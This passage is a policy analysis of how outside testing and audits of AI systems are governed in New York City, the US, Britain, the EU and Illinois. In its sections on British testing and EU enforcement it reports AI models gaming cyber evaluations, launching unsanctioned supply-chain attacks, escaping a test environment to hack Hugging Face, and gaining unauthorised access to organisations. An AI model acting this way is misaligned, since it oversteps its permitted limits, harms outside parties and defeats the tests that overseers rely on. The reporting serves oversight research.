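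The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some advised clients on fixing their tools and saw no conflict with independence. Others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict, and a couple avoided the word "auditor" for their own work because they wanted to give advice. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit and called it independent. Auditors were not licensed, and no professional body took complaints about them.

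The law had some useful side effects for companies. Auditors described clients who wrote down for the first time how their AI systems worked, or who bought help with wider problems than the audit covered. Gathering the documents for even a narrow audit can teach a company about its own software. But Groves and colleagues found little sign that applicants' interests shaped the audits.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

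A regulator with legal powers could have found out which employers were covered. But DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and an applicant who never learns about a tool is unlikely to complain about a missing audit. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025 and called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

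That gap is more informative than the low number of published audits, because both sides reviewed the same documents and nobody had to guess which employers the law covered. The 17 breaches are potential rather than proven, but the department missed two obvious chances to catch them when it did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

The city accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff to handle them and put its procedures in writing. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help inspectors with the hardest question, whether the law covers a tool, by showing how recruiters actually use the score.

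### Changes in 2026 and lessons for later laws

DCWP became a more forceful agency in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. It also has a new research division for data-heavy investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and worker protection, so the department has to divide its attention between these and bias audits. More inspectors would not close the gap in the law's coverage, but the department could narrow it by changing the three-part test, which is in its own rules.

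Much of researchers' advice for later audit laws would leave fewer choices to the audited company. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it does, so that any program that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, regardless of how much weight recruiters say they give it. Groves and colleagues suggest putting duties on vendors as well, setting standards for auditors and creating a body to oversee them, as in financial auditing. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and the regulator to keep all audits, old and new, on one public website. Canada already has a similar portal for its departments' impact assessments.

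The definition probably has to come before a public register. A register would make existing audits much easier to find, but it would still omit any employer that had declared itself exempt.

There is less evidence that lawmakers have taken this advice. Colorado's rules on bias in insurers' algorithms, which took effect a few months after New York's, did not require independent audits. Illinois later required frontier developers themselves to have yearly audits, which avoids New York's problem of auditing a tool through its customer, but there is no clear sign that New York's experience was the reason.

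## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments have set up teams that test frontier models themselves, often before their release. New York City, by contrast, left the testing of hiring software to auditors whom employers chose. No law requires developers to cooperate with the government teams, which rely on voluntary agreements. These agreements came after promises that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023.

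### The promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the promises an important first step towards meeting the companies' duty to ensure their products are safe before release.

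In the first of their eight commitments, the companies agreed that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models for dangers such as misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. They also promised, among other things, to share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

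In July the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. On a literal reading, a company that trailed the leaders could release its best model yet without outside testing. The later text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's current best. It still did not cover cheaper or slightly weaker models.

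In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the official wording. Three concerned red-teaming: whether a company did it internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the work covered the listed risks. A company scored a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

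The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored 0%.

A low score may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe publicly how they guard model weights. A company could earn the same point for a weekend of outside testing as for several months of it. The scores also don't show what the promises changed. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outsiders to test GPT-4 before it promised to do so.

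Some of this uncertainty was avoidable. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies, and they suggest requiring signatories to report after six months on what they did about each commitment. The commitments remained in place after the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody was checking whether companies kept them.

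### Two government testing teams

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, during President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter for saying "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights. The centre has been part of the standards agency NIST under all three names.

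Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, also dates from 2023. In August 2026, Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the US centre had roughly 30 staff and the British institute three times as many.

Each team first reaches an agreement with a developer. The US centre signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. In April of that year, the US and British governments agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. By December they had published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute also works with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

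The developer then provides the model, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal, so testers who see only refusals learn little about how dangerous the model is. The US agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which few private assessors could offer.

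The announcement of the US agreements gives no minimum testing time, though results depend on how long testers have and which version of the model they test. The British institute has found that letting a model use more computing power during a test changes how capable it appears. It also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release, published the results, and then received a checkpoint saved later in the model's development. The institute reported that this newer version was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. ARC had the same difficulty with GPT-4 in 2022, when it could test only early versions.

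The US centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. The British institute works on many of the same risks, but has also studied whether models would sabotage safety research, how well they persuade people, and whether they flatter users instead of correcting them.

After a US test, experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST presents the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do with the feedback. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that good evaluation takes sustained collaboration rather than one-off tests. Such collaboration probably improves methods, but it also makes the government a research partner of the companies it is assessing.

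The two teams differ most in what they publish. The British institute regularly reports on named American models. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models not yet released, but the public had seen only a few of these evaluations.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American teams tested the model between those dates. Their findings appeared on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

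The first exercise used ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. A model receives 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and must turn each into a working attack. It gets credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

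The second exercise, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to do the rest alone. K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
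| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 still outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 of the network attack on average.

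The single completed attack is the most important result because it means that K3 can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help once it has initial access. The same test could easily have ended with no completed attack, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. However, real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, had no penalty for setting off alarms, and was built to have a route through it.

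The table compares what the models can do, not what they will do for a customer. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore find a smaller gap than the table shows.

The testers ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. They called the assessment preliminary. Four days before the planned upload, neither government had an obvious way to delay a Chinese company's release, so the findings mainly helped people defending networks.

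### British results from 2026

The British institute's tests of American models have found much stronger hacking skills. The institute gives each model 95 exercises that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level exercises and became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. In its report on Mythos Preview, the institute advised organisations to apply security updates promptly, control access and keep logs, which they can do even if the developer changes nothing.

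By September the institute was also reporting on what models do without being asked. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A test of ability alone would not show this, because a model may be capable of such an attack but never attempt one.

The institute has disclosed problems with its own tests. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer can score higher than its skill warrants. More seriously, AI agents in one routine test took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during that incident, along with an account of the security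 changes it had made. Testing a dangerous model before release can cause harm, so a government tester needs some of the same precautions as the developer.

### The May agreements and the June order

On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

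A few days later the centre deleted the announcement. Gold reported that the White House had asked it to because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, noted that the White House then abruptly postponed the order and that Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with four main parts:

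1. Officials build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
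4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end when the developer releases the model to partners, although press reports often gave the public release as the end point. If a developer planned to give a covered model to a few banks and software companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August, almost two months before the public's. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also be within the wording of the order.

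The order defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the US centre tests for biological risks under its own agreements. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the homeland security department's cyber agency. NIST's director is only one of those they consult, and the order does not name the centre.

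It also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. But the government had other ways to apply pressure. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on security. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to approved partners for a time. Anthropic called the government's action overblown, and OpenAI said the approach was unsustainable. Both companies eventually released their models widely, but other developers could reasonably conclude that declining a voluntary review carried some risk.

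### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 4 August the administration briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on the process, which officials call the framework. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, and quoted an official as saying that the work was complete on schedule. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document as a current draft and could not establish whether it was final. The White House had no plans to publish it.

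Officials do not seem to have given a public reason for the secrecy. Forlini suggested national security and a wish to avoid input from outside experts as possible reasons, but found no evidence for either. When CNN asked about the process, a White House official said only that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the framework". Some people in Washington defended the broader approach as flexible, arguing that the technology would soon make fixed rules obsolete. However, officials can also revise a framework often after publishing it.

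On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Its signatories come from across the political spectrum and include Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute, the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. The organisations accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but they wanted the public to know the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

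The signatories' main concern was accountability. The framework would let the government see the most powerful models first, which they thought gave it the power to restrict everyone else's access. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could let those companies shape regulation in their own favour. Congress was considering laws on frontier AI without being able to read the administration's plan.

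The point about smaller developers is hard to answer, because a start-up that was not at the briefing would have to decide whether to hand over its most valuable asset without knowing what the government would do with it. Gold reported that even people at companies that had dealt with the government were confused about which types of model it would review.

### Whether a secret standard can be a norm

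The document can perhaps set a norm among the companies at the briefing. A norm depends on what the members of a group expect of one another, and very few companies train frontier models. If they have all seen the document, each may come to think that the others will follow it and would disapprove of a company that did not.

Companies would still need to know what the others do. A company that gives the government a month of early access cannot tell whether its rival gave a week or nothing unless somebody discloses it. Companies can volunteer this information. On 21 July Google said that it had given officials early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini noted. If several companies made such announcements, people would be more likely to notice when another company did not.

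Secrecy most limits the evidence that Finnemore and Sikkink recommend looking for, which is people justifying their departures from a rule. A journalist can't ask a company why it ignored a requirement that the journalist has never read. If a developer outside the group hasn't seen the requirement either, it can't deliberately comply with it, and nobody can fairly blame it for failing to.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because developers who saw the exact hacking tasks might train their models to do well or badly on them, and the tasks might also help attackers. Some of the rules are public. Anyone can read in the June order that the test is classified, that the NSA decides which models qualify and that access can last up to 30 days. But the public does not know how capable a model must be to qualify, or what officials will do if they find something alarming.

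Early government access could become an expected part of releasing a powerful model, since it is publicly known that governments get it. It is much harder to see how a particular testing standard could become a norm beyond the companies that have read it.

### The US centre and the White House

The US centre might have been the natural body to explain such a standard in public, but in June the administration told it to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal. Gold's sources added that the centre could not attend meetings with other agencies. Some officials wanted to move the testing to the NSA. Others replied that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

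Its directors also kept leaving. The first director of 2026, a former Anthropic researcher, left in April after four days, and the next resigned within months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

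The Associated Press gave a fuller account on 8 November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

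The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned from his science advisers, and said he would ensure continued American leadership. The administration had obtained a voluntary safety pact from leading companies in September, but had not said how it would monitor that either.

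The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote that it had stopped. NIST's website lists work on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, open for comment until February 2027. But the model assessments it lists from 2026 are all of Chinese models. American models appear in the Kimi K3 assessment only as a comparison. The last joint pre-release test of an American model that the two governments published was of o1, in December 2024.

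This pattern fits the centre's official mandate. Under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre must evaluate American and foreign systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. It takes no fees from the companies it tests, so it avoids the financial pressure that worries critics of private auditors. But an unfavourable report on an American model could give foreign regulators a reason to act, and the same small staff would have to both write the report and argue against the regulation.

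## Outside evaluation under the European Union's code of practice

American and British officials can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. Since August 2025, the European Union has legally required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand access to those models and fine developers. The expectation that outsiders will do the evaluating comes from a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The law itself doesn't require outside evaluators.

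### What signing the code gives a company

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning highly capable models whose harms could spread widely through the EU. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

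Article 55 covers these duties in only a few lines, and the code explains how to meet them. Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in that chapter.

The European Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, requires a developer that doesn't sign to show "alternative adequate means" of complying. Signing therefore saves a company from having to devise its own method and defend it to the regulator. The company could still face enforcement, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A future European standard would give developers more legal protection,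 since the Act presumes that a developer who follows such a standard complies with the duties the standard covers.

### The assessment cycle

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it goes through these steps.

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others, such as risks to privacy or democratic processes, and writes scenarios of how each harm could happen.
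2. **Analyse them.** It tests the model, studies past incidents and other outside information, and estimates how likely and severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or just a label such as "moderate".
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The developer defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin, for example because its tests may have underestimated the model. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and start again from the first step.
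4. **Report to the AI Office.** This is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report explains why the developer went ahead and what would make that decision wrong. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

The developer must repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for release no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident. If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A company that wants to let its model browse the web three months after launch would probably have to reassess it first.

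A developer's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. No update is needed if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model already assessed.

The developer makes all these decisions itself. The AI Office does not approve launches and might not see the report until launch day. If it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim version without delay.

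### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Independent outsiders must evaluate the model alongside the developer's own staff whenever the developer carries out the full assessment. The full assessment is required before the model goes on the market and again when the report needs one of the updates above, although the developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Quick automated checks during training don't require outsiders.

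A developer may do without them in two situations:

- **The model is similar to a safe one.** The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that meets the code's conditions for a reference.
- **Nobody suitable is available.** The developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified.

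In the second case the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify how much weight to give that uncertainty, and doesn't automatically delay the release. Starting early matters because the code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A search and an evaluation of that length take eight weeks together, so a company that wants to launch in six weeks can't do one after the other.

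A developer that uses no outside evaluators must justify this in its report to the AI Office. If it does use them, it doesn't have to follow their advice, but it must explain why it chose them, include any available reports from them, and describe whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed.

### How a smaller model can skip the outside test

In a hypothetical case, a developer released a large model in January after a full assessment with outside evaluators. In April it wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version, and it runs the same short benchmarks on both models. The results below are invented, and a higher score means a more capable model.

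| Risk | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 64 | 51 |
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 58 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 55 |
| Loss of control | 48 | 40 |

The small model never scores higher, so it meets one of the three conditions. The other two are that the developer foresees no materially different way the small model could cause harm, and knows of no difference in its design, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Both models have the same tools and filters, and the developer finds no other reason for concern. It explains its reasoning to the AI Office and releases the small model without an outside evaluation.

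But if the small model could run code unattended for hours and the large one couldn't, an attacker might use that ability for a long break-in that the benchmarks don't measure. The developer would then probably need outside evaluators for cyberattacks and loss of control. It could still rely on the exception for the other two risks, because the comparison is made one risk at a time.

Suppose that in June researchers discover that the large model gives serious help with making a pathogen, so the model can no longer serve as a safe reference for that risk. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for the small model. The small model could stay on sale in the meantime, unless the discovery also showed that its own risks might be unacceptable. The developer would then have to act sooner.

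This exception is reasonable in principle, since skilled evaluators are scarce and testing a weaker copy of a well-tested model is a poor use of their time. But the reference model doesn't need to have had an outside evaluation. Any model that was on the market before the code was published can qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer also runs the comparison itself and may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.

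The code is less clear about whether the small model could become the reference for a third one. A reference model released after the code must have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere the code treats the parts a developer skipped as unfinished. A strict reading would therefore prevent a chain of exemptions.

### Qualifications and access

Outside evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models. They must also have proper information security and agree to keep any trade secrets they need to see confidential. For evaluation teams in general, the code's examples of suitable qualifications are a PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years' relevant work.

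Under the code, evaluators should get much more than the public product. Depending on the test, the developer may need to show them the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. It should also supply relevant information about training data and earlier tests, enough computing power, and engineers who can fix problems that make the model look weaker than it is. The code would make limits like those ARC faced with GPT-4 harder to defend today. But it calls for "adequate" access and repeatedly adds "as appropriate", so a developer and an evaluator could still easily disagree about what it requires.

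Under the code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. This definition is strict as written, but the code doesn't specify who should pay the evaluator or how much work from one client amounts to dependence.

After release, developers must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with the same exception for similar models. This part of the code resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Developers can still choose which evaluators to admit, as long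 as they publish suitable criteria.

The chapter contains less on outside checks of the company itself. A developer must assign someone to assure its board, or a similar body, that its risk procedures are adequate, with external help "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for this and other responsibilities. External assurance would be closer to an audit than to a model test, but the code doesn't require an annual audit.

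### How the rule changed during drafting

Under the first draft, from November 2024, signatories were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The passage, which The Decoder quoted, named the AI Office and suitable third parties as possible testers but did not define "sufficient".

By March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and no numerical performance indicators. The final chapter has ten. Its rule on outside evaluation no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester, but it is more precise about the evaluators' qualifications, access and time, which makes it harder for a developer to present a token exercise as independent testing. The rule is also more precise about when a developer can do without outside evaluators, and allows this in two cases.

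CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the burden of the external risk assessments in the third draft and argued that the draft's disclosure rules threatened trade secrets. Google later signed the final code but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. Confidentiality agreements partly address this concern. Developers can also remove sensitive commercial information from anything they publish, but they can't remove it from the AI Office's copy of the report, where only national security law justifies redactions.

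The cost is harder to judge because the code sets no price or budget for an evaluation. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for support and are allowed to give less detail in their reports. For a leading developer, a month of an outside team's time probably costs little compared with training a frontier model, and the delay may be a bigger concern than the fee.

The shortage of qualified evaluators is a stronger argument for the exemption, because a developer may find no one to hire. But exempting developers after a failed search leaves the public with less-tested models and gives developers little incentive to help create more evaluators. A rule that postponed the riskiest releases until somebody could test them would provide that incentive, but it would also let a few evaluators become a bottleneck.

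Campaigners have used the rule to judge companies whether or not they signed the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the rule with the outside testing of models from eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies. When the code came out, CSET suggested that it might also shape expectations for frontier developers outside Europe.

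### Who signed and who declined

Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to excerpts from the Commission's list on the site AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

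Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act on outside evaluation, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing but not an independent tester. Meta still has to comply with the Act, and it may find it awkward to argue that testing by its own staff is an adequate alternative when its main rivals have promised to bring in outside evaluators.

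The public cannot easily tell how well the signatories keep that promise. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but need not name the outside evaluators. If a model counts as similarly safe, its developer doesn't have to publish a summary at all. The developer can therefore skip both the outside evaluation and the summary in which people might have noticed its absence. Developers may disclose more in their system cards, but the code does not oblige them to tell the public that they used an exception.

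### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, says that the office can have a model taken off the market. According to the law firm Sorainen, rules adopted in July cover how the Commission conducts evaluations, including access through an API.

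The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit has 36 people. That is well under half the size of the British institute. Pisonero Hernández had earlier counted 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140 staff. The office also has a scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure channel.

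The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and how they dealt with outsiders' safety recommendations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that companies can receive a second request and then a fine if they don't answer.

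Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them. In an October speech in Dublin, she again listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests.

That same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, added that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

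Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Signatories have promised to assess risks throughout development, but a voluntary code probably can't give the Commission powers that it lacks under the Act. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found that legal experts questioned the reach of those powers while the EU insisted that its rules were sufficient. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could punish a developer for poorly evaluating a model it sells but would have much less power to act when an experimental model escapes during a test.

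By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly identified the companies that received its safety requests or published their answers. No fine or order to withdraw a model under these powers appears to have become public. The AI Office has asked developers about outside evaluation, but the public doesn't yet know what the office considers adequate or what happens to a developer that falls short.

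## Yearly audits of frontier developers under Illinois law

Developers that sign the European code promise to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions. In Illinois, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow the state's safety rules and their own. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the first state to require this. The requirement starts in 2028, so the wording of the law is the only evidence so far of how it will work.

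### Which companies need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". A company belongs to this group if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

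The operations add up over a model's development. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model counts. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so some models that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk will fall outside the Illinois law. A model whose developer found a way to train it with fewer operations than the Illinois threshold will also fall outside the law, however capable it is.

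A company with less revenue whose model exceeds the computing threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need an auditor.

These conditions leave less room for interpretation than New York City's hiring law, which employers could avoid by deciding that their software didn't influence hiring decisions enough to be covered. A developer knows its revenue and roughly how much computing it used. From January 2027, each large developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Very few companies train such models, so people would probably notice if one were missing from the list.

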